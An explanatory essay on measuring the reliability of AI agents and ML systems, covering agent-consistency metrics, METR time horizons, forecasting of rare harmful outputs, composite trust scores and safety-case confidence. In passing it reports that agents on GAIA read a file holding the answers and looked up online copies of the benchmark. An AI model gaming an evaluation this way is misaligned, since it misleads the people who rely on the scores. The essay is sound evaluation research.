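Real agents are somewhere between A and B. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the result of every run. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were unanimous, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. Much of an agent's unreliability therefore seems to come from particular tasks. But a few unanimous runs are weak evidence about any one task, because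 an agent with a 45% chance of failing a task still has a 5% chance of completing it five times in a row.

### Twelve metrics in four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues surveyed safety practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car making, and used it to define four dimensions of reliability. They measure these with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

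| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Choice of actions | Whether runs use similar kinds of action in similar proportions |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take their actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How little the cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
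| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats or tool names change, relative to normal accuracy |
| | Prompt | Accuracy on reworded requests, relative to normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the expected calibration error |
| | Discrimination | The AUROC of the agent's stated confidence |
| | Brier | 1 minus the Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
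| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity when it does break one |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA's questions require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The study used the 165 questions in the benchmark's validation set. In τ-bench, an agent deals with simulated airline customers and changes their bookings. The study used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24. The researchers ran each task five times, tried five rewordings of each request, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was and used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge whether the agent had broken any rules.

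Each robustness score is the accuracy under the changed conditions divided by the normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% on reworded requests scores 0.9.

The safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations),

where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. Suppose one agent commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks, and another deletes a customer's records in 1% of tasks. Both score 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare disasters, but the safety score has the same weakness. Aviation requires a catastrophic failure condition to be about a million times rarer than a minor one, while these weights treat the worst violation as only four times as bad as the mildest. A reviewer on PREreview, a site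 for reviews of preprints, adds that the judge's own reliability is uncertain.

Agents generally chose similar actions from run to run but varied the order. Most handled tool failures well, but on GAIA several became much less accurate when the request was reworded. Recent models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Calibration improved, but on τ-bench most models' confidence distinguished their successes from their failures no better than chance.

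Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models can solve a task in more ways. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to zero wherever they could, though results still varied because of rounding and the load on the providers' servers. Reasoning models don't offer this setting, so they ran at their defaults, which may have made them look less consistent than they would have at zero.

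### Correcting the outcome-consistency score

The preprint's formula for outcome consistency was wrong, as four readers pointed out independently. Princeton University's *Methodology* gives the original version. If p̂ is the share of successes in K runs of a task, then

Old score = 1 − s² / (p̂(1 − p̂)),

where s² is the sample variance, the sum of squared differences from p̂ divided by K − 1. A negative score counted as 0.

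With 4 successes in 5 runs, p̂ is 0.8. Each success differs from this by 0.2 and the failure by 0.8, so the squared differences add up to 4 × 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.8. Dividing by 4 gives a variance of 0.2. The score is 1 − 0.2/0.16 = −0.25, which becomes 0. Any mix of successes and failures gives −0.25, so the old metric was the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

The new score is (2p̂ − 1)², or 0.36 in this case.

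| Successes in 5 runs | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, Rabanser and colleagues attribute the mistake to dividing by K − 1 instead of K. This explains the negative numbers but not the zeros. When every result is a 1 or a 0, the variance calculated with K is p̂(1 − p̂), so the old formula would still have given 1 − 1 = 0 for any mix of 1s and 0s. Changing the denominator to 0.25, the largest variance any success rate can produce, fixed the metric. The score then becomes 1 − p̂(1 − p̂)/0.25, which equals (2p̂ − 1)².

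The new score tends to be somewhat too high when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but five runs will often split 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 by chance, and its average score is 0.2. The score is too high by 4p(1 − p)/K on average, where p is the true success probability and K is the number of runs. The score does describe the observed runs, which is what Rabanser and colleagues say they want, but a buyer cares more about how the agent will do on the next run.

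An agent that always fails has an outcome consistency of 1, so the metric is useful only alongside accuracy. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds on 16.7% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while another agent succeeds on 66.5% and scores 0.69. An agent that solved only one easy task, always in the same way, and correctly predicted that it would fail at everything else could achieve perfect overall reliability. This is because the metrics are intended to let a system of limited ability count as reliable at what it does.

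### Does reliability lag accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues' main finding is that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. They calculate overall reliability by averaging the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier metric as the predictability score.

The final version of the paper added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, the newest from May 2026. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues also closed several loopholes in GAIA. Agents had been able to open a file that contained the answers, and many had gone directly to copies of the benchmark online.

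The tracker's scores for the 15 agents show where the difference between accuracy and reliability comes from.

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Consistency | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |

Reliability lags behind accuracy, but by far less than the raw ranges suggest. The range is 63 percentage points for accuracy and 18 for reliability, but the two aren't comparable because even the worst agent has a reliability of 0.69, so no agent could beat it by more than 0.31. As a share of the possible improvement, the best agent's advantage over the worst is 76% for accuracy and 58% for reliability.

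The average also combines very different trends. Robustness is nearly at its maximum for most agents, so it can hardly rise. Predictability varies a lot, partly because it depends on accuracy. For example, an agent that always claims to be certain gets a Brier metric equal to its accuracy. Consistency is therefore the main source of the lag, but the four most accurate agents also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency.

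The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the best agents are still too inconsistent for work that nobody checks. The highest outcome consistency is 0.87. An agent would get this score if one run in five had a different outcome from the others on a fifth of its tasks, and all runs agreed on the rest.

In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss how they might be wrong. If the current trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in three years. They reject this projection because they expect each further tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the last. That may well be true of failure rates, but their reliability score isn't a probability, so a score of 0.99 doesn't mean that an agent fails once in a hundred tasks.

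They also accept that unpredictable failures would stop mattering if agents were accurate enough, which they say means 99.9% to 99.999% for high-stakes autonomous work. Neither benchmark is big enough to demonstrate that level of accuracy. Even an agent that never failed on the 26 airline tasks could have a failure rate of up to 11% on new tasks of the same kind, at 95% confidence, and repeating the same 26 tasks wouldn't lower that bound.

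### Failing at a constant rate

Unlike these metrics, METR's time horizon takes account of how long a task is, measured by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's original suite has 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning.

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent fails at a constant rate λ for every minute that a person would need. This is the classical failure-rate model with a different unit of exposure. The probability of completing a task of length t is

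S(t) = e^(−λt),

so doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The 50% time horizon is then a half-life, and the horizon for any other success rate q follows from it:

T_q = T₅₀ × ln q / ln 0.5.

The 80% horizon should be 0.322 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many steps, a mistake at any step can ruin the whole task, and agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

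An agent with a half-life of one hour has a failure rate λ of about 0.7 per hour of human work. An engineer can't compare this rate with a limit on dangerous failures per hour of operation, because the agent may do an hour of human work in five minutes, and because "failure" here means only that it did not complete the task correctly.

If the failure rate were constant, a model's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, but METR's measured 80% horizons are shorter than that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considers close enough given the noise. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper on the method, reports that models' 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The gap is wider for Claude Opus 4.5. METR put its 50% horizon on the original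 suite at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, whereas a constant rate predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes.

Two other curves fit better because each has an extra parameter. The failure rate of the Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, stays constant if κ is 1 and rises if κ is above 1. METR uses a log-logistic curve, S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/T₅₀)^β). The table compares the curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour. For the Weibull and log-logistic curves, κ = 0.82 and β = 1 are chosen to give an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

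| Required success rate | Constant rate | Weibull | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 6 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 20 seconds | 36 seconds |

The last row matters most for safety, but no measurements support it. METR's paper says the dataset is too small to measure even the 95% horizon confidently. The curves also give different predictions for long tasks. On a four-hour task, the same agent would succeed 6% of the time with a constant failure rate, 12% under the Weibull curve and 20% under the log-logistic curve.

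In 2026, Fergus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord then withdrew his hypothesis and concluded that agents probably become less likely to fail as a task proceeds.

### Why the curve can't settle the question

Zhao argues that this conclusion doesn't follow, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate within each task, with a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. It then succeeds on 73% of 30-minute tasks and 59% of one-hour tasks. With a single constant rate, it would succeed on only 54% of the one-hour tasks (0.733²). The failure rate seems to fall as tasks get longer only because the longer tasks on which the agent succeeds are mostly the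 easy ones. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

Repeated runs of the same task show whether the failure rate changes during a task. Two attempts at a one-hour task involve as much work as one attempt at a two-hour task. If the failure rate is constant within every task, the probability that both attempts succeed equals the success rate on two-hour tasks, even if some tasks are harder than others. If the failure rate rises during a task, the probability that both succeed is higher than the two-hour success rate, because the second hour of a task is riskier than the first. It is lower if the failure rate falls.

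Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no significant evidence that any model's failure rate falls during a task. For all five leading models in the original data, the results suggested that the rate rises. An analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, is also consistent with a rising rate. In that analysis, the 50% horizon for succeeding four times out of four was about 2.3 times shorter than for a single success, whereas a constant failure rate would make it four times shorter.

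The evidence for a rising rate is weaker in METR's newer suite. When Zhao used all the tasks, the results for nine of the ten leading models pointed to a rising rate. None did when Zhao used only the tasks that people had timed, or only those with estimated times. The smaller samples may explain part of this, but the apparent rise may also come from combining the two kinds of tasks.

The test also makes two assumptions that METR's data can't verify. One is that repeated runs fail independently once task difficulty is accounted for. If the same server fault spoiled several runs at once, their outcomes would agree more often and the failure rate would appear to rise, so Zhao also compared runs that started at different times. The other assumption is that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a two-hour task. If longer tasks are also harder per minute, the failure rate will appear to rise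 within a task even when it is constant.

A more direct approach is to lengthen the same task, as *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did in 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a constant chance of failure per step fitted best. In the others, the model was often nearly perfect up to some length and then failed abruptly. Overall, the results support Ord's original idea, but the study compared only three shapes of curve, none with a failure rate that falls as the task goes on, so it couldn't have found the pattern that Hamilton reported.

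A half-life is a reasonable rough description of an agent's performance on tasks near its 50% horizon, but it does not justify claiming 99% success on short tasks. Testers can measure that success rate directly by running many short tasks.

### Behaviours too rare to appear in testing

Some failures are too rare for even a large test to rule out. Suppose testers send a model 10,000 requests and it never helps anyone make a chemical weapon. The rule of three limits the rate to 3 in 10,000, but a company that handles a billion requests could still see up to 300,000 cases.

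In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues try to predict such behaviour from a much smaller test. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. This estimate can be informative even if the behaviour never occurs in the test. A language model assigns a probability to every possible piece of text, so testers with access to those probabilities can calculate, without sampling a million answers, that a particular harmful answer has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing.

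The queries with the highest elicitation probabilities account for most of the risk, and a larger set will usually contain a query with an even higher probability. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities follow a regular pattern as the number of queries grows, and extrapolated that pattern with a straight line on a log-log plot.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10^(−4.5), so the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If it shrinks by a quarter with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst of a million queries will have an exponent of −6 × 0.75⁴, or about −1.9, which is a probability of about 1.3%. A user who sent that query a few dozen times would have a fair chance of getting the harmful answer.

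The forecast is very sensitive to the slope of the line. If the exponent shrank by 20% each time instead of 25%, the probability for a million queries would be 0.35%. If the exponent shrank by 30%, the probability would be 3.6%. Jones and colleagues report successful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. Forecasting from thousands of queries to billions would extend the line further.

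The method relies on test queries that resemble those the model will receive in use, and on a test set large enough to show how the worst cases behave. If users find a new way of phrasing a harmful request, the old line gives little information about it. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecasts once the model is in use. Developers can also search for queries that produce the behaviour. This can uncover cases a random sample would miss, but it doesn't show how often users will send such queries.

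Butler and Finelli's extrapolation from a program's bug history had a similar weakness, since it relied on a trend continuing far beyond the data. The new method at least starts from probabilities that testers can measure for individual queries. These probabilities are harder to measure for an agent than for a chatbot that gives one answer. The probability that an agent deletes a database depends on every action it takes and on what each tool returns, so testers usually have to estimate it by running the whole task many times.

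## Combined scores, thresholds and safety cases

Testing a system may give a developer a failure rate, a calibration error, a coverage figure and a monitor's false alarm rate. To decide whether to deploy the system, the developer can combine these measures into a weighted score, set a threshold for each one, or write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

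### One score from five measures

*A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) proposes a holistic reliability score for image models. It is a weighted average of five scores, each between 0 and 1.

| Property | Score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of ordinary test images the model gets right |
| Robustness to distribution shift | Accuracy on shifted images divided by ordinary accuracy, averaged over three shifts |
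| Robustness to attack | Accuracy when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 3/255, divided by ordinary accuracy |
| Calibration | 1 − ECE/0.5, with the ECE averaged over ordinary and shifted images |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | AUROC, averaged over four detection methods |

Corso and colleagues say the weights should depend on the application, but they used equal weights throughout. They scored 521 models on three tasks: identifying animals, classifying land use and finding cancer in tissue samples. Combining several models into an ensemble raised the best score by 0.12 on average.

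They also found that most pairs of the five measures were only weakly related, with one measure explaining less than a fifth of the variation in the other (an R² below 0.2). A developer who measures only accuracy therefore learns little about the other four. This is also a reason to distrust the average, because an average of 0.7 doesn't show which of the five is low. Corso and colleagues accept that averaging loses this detail.

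A detector that ignores its input can also get a high score. Suppose a cancer detector always answers "no cancer" with 50% confidence, whatever the image, and half the images in every test set show cancer. Its accuracy is 0.5. No shift or attack can change its answer, so both robustness scores are 1. It is perfectly calibrated, so its calibration score is also 1, and its AUROC is 0.5. The average is 0.8. A detector with 95% accuracy and scores of 0.9 for shift, 0.1 for attack, 0.8 for calibration and 0.75 for unfamiliar inputs would get only 0.7.

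### The Confiance.ai method

The French research programme Confiance.ai treats the problem as a choice between options that are each better in some respects. *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023) describes four steps.

1. Arrange the attributes that make up trustworthiness in a tree.
2. Measure each attribute.
3. Convert each result to a common scale, from 0 for a complete lack of the property to 1 for complete satisfaction.
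4. Combine the converted results.

They concede that nobody can measure trustworthiness in the strict sense because, unlike length, it has no reference quantity to compare it with. They also warn that a weighted sum, the usual way of combining results, assumes that the criteria don't interact.

One alternative they suggest is the Choquet integral. For two criteria it is

Score = lower result + m × (higher result − lower result),

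where m is how much the better result counts for on its own. With results of 0.9 and 0.3, m = 0.5 gives the ordinary average, 0.6. If a good result on one criterion is worth little without the other, m might be 0.2, and the score drops to 0.42. In 2023 this step was still work in progress. A year later, Mattioli, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI*, based it on a kind of algebra in which taking a maximum or minimum replaces addition.

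The *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*, used in a 2025 competition to build an automatic weld inspector, scores each system by a weighted sum of performance (30%), robustness (25%), detection of unfamiliar images (20%), uncertainty (15%), new types of weld (5%) and gradual drift (5%). It assigns a cost of 3,000 to passing a bad weld and 30 to rejecting a good one. But this cost makes up only 40% of the performance score, so through that score it can lower the total by at most 12 points out of 100 before rescaling, however many bad welds the system passes. Passing bad welds also lowers other parts of the total. The organisers checked that a system that always answers "OK" gets a very low score, a test that the holistic reliability score would fail.

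### Two systems with the same total

Suppose a carmaker uses the competition's weights, without rescaling, to compare two pedestrian-detection systems.

| Measure | Weight | System E | System F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Uncertainty | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Robustness | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| New types of scene | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
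| Drift | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Total | | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The detection scores are AUROCs, so system F's monitor is no better than chance. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it catches about 5% of unfamiliar inputs. System E's monitor catches about 75% at that rate, if the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width.

The argument for letting a good result on one measure compensate for a bad result on another is that this sometimes happens in actual driving. Suppose the car handles every rejected input safely, and the models in systems E and F are both wrong on half of the unfamiliar inputs that their monitors accept. On familiar inputs, E makes an undetected error 0.4% of the time and F 0.2%.

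| Share of inputs that are unfamiliar | Error rate, system E | Error rate, system F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.40% | 0.20% |
| 1 in 20 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

System F is safer as long as fewer than about 1 in 176 inputs are unfamiliar. A carmaker that rejected System F because its monitor is useless might put the more dangerous system on the road.

One argument against letting strong scores compensate for weak ones is that the weights stay fixed when conditions change. If neither model was trained on data that included snow, a 20% weight for the monitor can't be right in both summer and winter. A high total can also hide a failure that no other strength makes up for, which is why Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score for language-model agents. Compensation is reasonable when developers calculate it in a common unit, such as the failures or injuries in the second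 table, and hard to justify otherwise.

Some composite scores limit how far high ratings can make up for a low one. The Lamarr Institute's *The FRIES Trust Score* describes a method that multiplies three ratings from 0 to 10 for each aspect of trust and takes the cube root. Ratings of 10, 10 and 1 give 4.6. A rating of 0 can reduce the overall score to zero, whatever the other ratings are.

*Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025) avoids choosing one set of weights by deriving a score from many sampled user preferences. It reports better results than plain averaging on two collections of language-model tests. This method may suit someone choosing a chatbot, but user preferences leave out people who are affected by a system without using it, such as pedestrians near a self-driving car.

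### Minimum thresholds

If the carmaker requires at least 0.9 for the detection of unfamiliar inputs, system F fails regardless of its other scores. Corso and colleagues found weak correlations between the measures, so a model selected on four of them could have almost any value on the fifth. This supports setting a minimum for every measure that matters.

If a system must meet a minimum on each of six measures, one that barely meets them all passes, while one that does much better on five and misses the sixth by 0.01 fails. Developers should compare each minimum with a confidence bound instead of the raw test result, because otherwise a system that is below the minimum could pass by luck. Using the bound makes passing harder, and each added measure makes it harder still. A good system with a 95% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests has only a 36% chance of passing them all.

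Someone also has to choose the minimums. Corso and colleagues set none, because acceptable values depend on the use. They give aviation's failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour as an example and cite DO-178C for it, but that standard sets no failure rate for software.

### What current standards require

The main international documents on cars and on industrial safety leave these numbers to developers.

| Document | Scope | Status | What it asks of developers |
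|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Hazards in road vehicles that arise without a malfunction | Standard, 2022 | Set criteria for the remaining risk and show that the vehicle meets them |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Publicly available specification, 2024 | Derive safety requirements for the AI component and argue that it meets them |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety in any industry | Technical report, 2024 | Nothing binding; it describes properties, risks and methods |
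| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | The same | Planned as the successor to TR 5469 | Requirements in place of descriptions |

ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and TR 5469 set no minimum accuracy or maximum miss rate for a trained model.

In aviation, the rules on AI are unfinished. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to EASA, they respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which asks for an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure. Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* lists AI assurance, human factors and ethics among the subjects covered. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. In a paper for a September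 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still referred to NPA 2025-07 and to a "Proposed Issue 03" of its guidance, so neither appears to have been final.

SAE International and EUROCAE, an American and a European standards body, have worked together on AI in aircraft since 2019. Publication of their joint standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, has been postponed repeatedly. In mid-2025, EUROCAE's target was 31 December 2025. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming for June 2026. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. EUROCAE's target for a companion document with supporting information is June 2027. The draft released for comment in EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) is titled as a process standard, which suggests that it continues the tradition of development assurance.

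Pai wrote in 2025 that the available aviation guidance explained neither how to derive a model's requirements from a safety objective nor which metrics and values are acceptable. The lack of a derivation method matters more, because a universal minimum would make little sense. Pai's sign detector, for example, can miss one image in ten only because it gets twelve chances and its failure is minor. If developers choose their own numbers, a regulator has to be able to check the reasoning behind them.

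### From a test result to a safety claim

A safety case sets out that reasoning. Many engineers draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, a kind of diagram that connects claims to the evidence below them and the assumptions beside them. For a pedestrian detector that has passed 30,000 test encounters, the argument might have four claims.

1. The detector failed in none of the test encounters. This assumes that the labels are right.
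2. In encounters like these, its failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴, with 95% confidence. This assumes that the tests were independent and that nobody tuned the model on them.
3. In use, its failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴. This assumes that the roads resemble the test and that the model hasn't changed.
4. The car meets its safety objective for pedestrians. This assumes that the hazard analysis is right, including how often the detector and the radar fail together.

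The 95% covers only the element of luck in the second claim. Doubt about the other assumptions can easily matter more. Let x be the probability that the argument is wrong and y the failure probability it claims. If the argument is wrong, the system could fail every time, so

Probability of failure ≤ (1 − x)y + x.

With x = 5% and y = 10⁻⁴, the limit is about 5%. Even if the system failed on only 1% of demands when the argument was wrong, the doubt would add 5 × 10⁻⁴ to the failure probability, five times the claimed value. Anyone who claims a very low failure probability therefore has to be almost certain that the argument is right.

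According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, an argument is valid under UL 4600 if evidence supports every claim and that evidence is factual and objective. An argument can meet both conditions and still leave a lot of doubt. *Safe AI* (2022) describes one way to express that doubt, eliminative induction, which lists every reason the argument might be wrong and records how many the developers have ruled out. Ruling out three of five reasons doesn't make a claim 60% likely to be true, because one of the remaining two might be enough to refute it.

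Other researchers calculate a number for confidence in a safety case. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) uses a Bayesian network to pass confidence estimates up through the argument, and describes the subject as an open research field.

### Subjective logic

Simon Burton, Benjamin Herd and colleagues use subjective logic, a form of probability that separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. An opinion about a claim has three parts that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. It also has a base rate a, usually 0.5, which is the probability of the claim before any evidence. With r observations for the claim and s against it,

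b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2),

and the expected probability is b + au. With no evidence, the opinion is (0, 0, 1). With 49 observations on each side, it is (0.49, 0.49, 0.02). The expected probability is 0.5 in both cases, but only in the second does anyone have grounds for it.

Assessors have to be careful about which claim their counts support. After 300 encounters without a failure, the formula gives a belief of 300/302, or 0.993, that the detector will find the next pedestrian. Using 0.993 as the belief that its failure probability is below 10⁻⁴ would be badly wrong. With a prior that treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, that claim has only about a 3% chance of being true after the 300 encounters.

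Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, extend the method to whole safety cases. They give every claim an opinion and every link a rule for combining opinions. When a conclusion needs two independent claims to be true, and both base rates are 0.5, the rule is

b = b₁b₂ + (b₁u₂ + u₁b₂)/3 and d = d₁ + d₂ − d₁d₂.

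Each inference is also assigned an opinion, since the conclusion might not follow even from true premises. In their example, Herd and colleagues give every inference a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05, and assume that the conclusion is false if the premises are. The belief in the conclusion is then 0.95 times the belief in the premises, and the disbelief is the same for both.

The table applies these rules to the third claim about the pedestrian detector. The first row comes from the test result and the second from an expert's judgement.

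| Claim | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴ in encounters like the test | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0 |
| The roads resemble the test | 0.700 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| Both | 0.728 | 0.145 | 0.127 |
| The failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴ in use | 0.692 | 0.145 | 0.163 |

Unlimited testing would raise the belief in the first row to 1, but the belief in the last row to only 0.728. Better evidence about the roads, with an opinion of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), would raise it to 0.827. The calculation is useful here because it shows which evidence to collect next.

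The rules also assume that the evidence is independent. Eighteen successes and no failures give an uncertainty of 0.1. If two teams each report an opinion based on the same 18 tests, and an assessor combines the opinions as if they were independent, the uncertainty falls to about 0.05 without any new tests. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption often fails, for example when several metrics come from one dataset. They offer an averaging rule for dependent evidence but leave a systematic treatment to future work.

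### Can anyone check a confidence of 69%?

In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the methods then available for calculating confidence in safety arguments. Researchers had usually supported their methods with an example that gave a plausible answer, and seldom with an experiment or a study of past cases. Graydon and Holloway showed that the methods could also give implausible answers, and concluded that they needed more validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system. Researchers have kept proposing new methods, including *Certus* (2025), a specialised language for assessing confidence.

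The example in Herd and colleagues' paper shows how such a number can depend on presentation. Even with perfect evidence, belief in the top claim is only about 0.86, because the argument has three levels of inference, each valued at 0.95, and 0.95³ is about 0.86. If someone split each inference into two for clarity and gave each half 0.95, the belief would fall to about 0.74, although the evidence and the system were the same. An assessor could avoid this by giving the smaller steps higher values, but no data determine what those values should be.

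Testers would have to check such numbers the same way they check a model's stated probabilities. Of the safety claims that assessors give 90% confidence, about 90% should turn out to be true. With ten such claims, well-calibrated assessors would be wrong about one on average, and assessors who are right only 80% of the time would be wrong about two, a difference too small to detect. Detecting it reliably would take hundreds of claims, and the fleet may not operate long enough to settle a claim about a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Herd and colleagues also report that few practitioners use numerical confidence, mainly because it takes extra work and comes with too little guidance.

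The objection is decisive against approving a system because confidence in it exceeds some number, such as 0.9. It is much weaker against using the numbers to find the weakest part of an argument, provided that the same part comes out weakest across a reasonable range of opinions. Companies could also check assessors' judgment on claims that are settled sooner. For example, if an assessor is 90% confident that no more than 1% of next winter's encounters will be of a kind missing from the test, the company can check that claim by spring.
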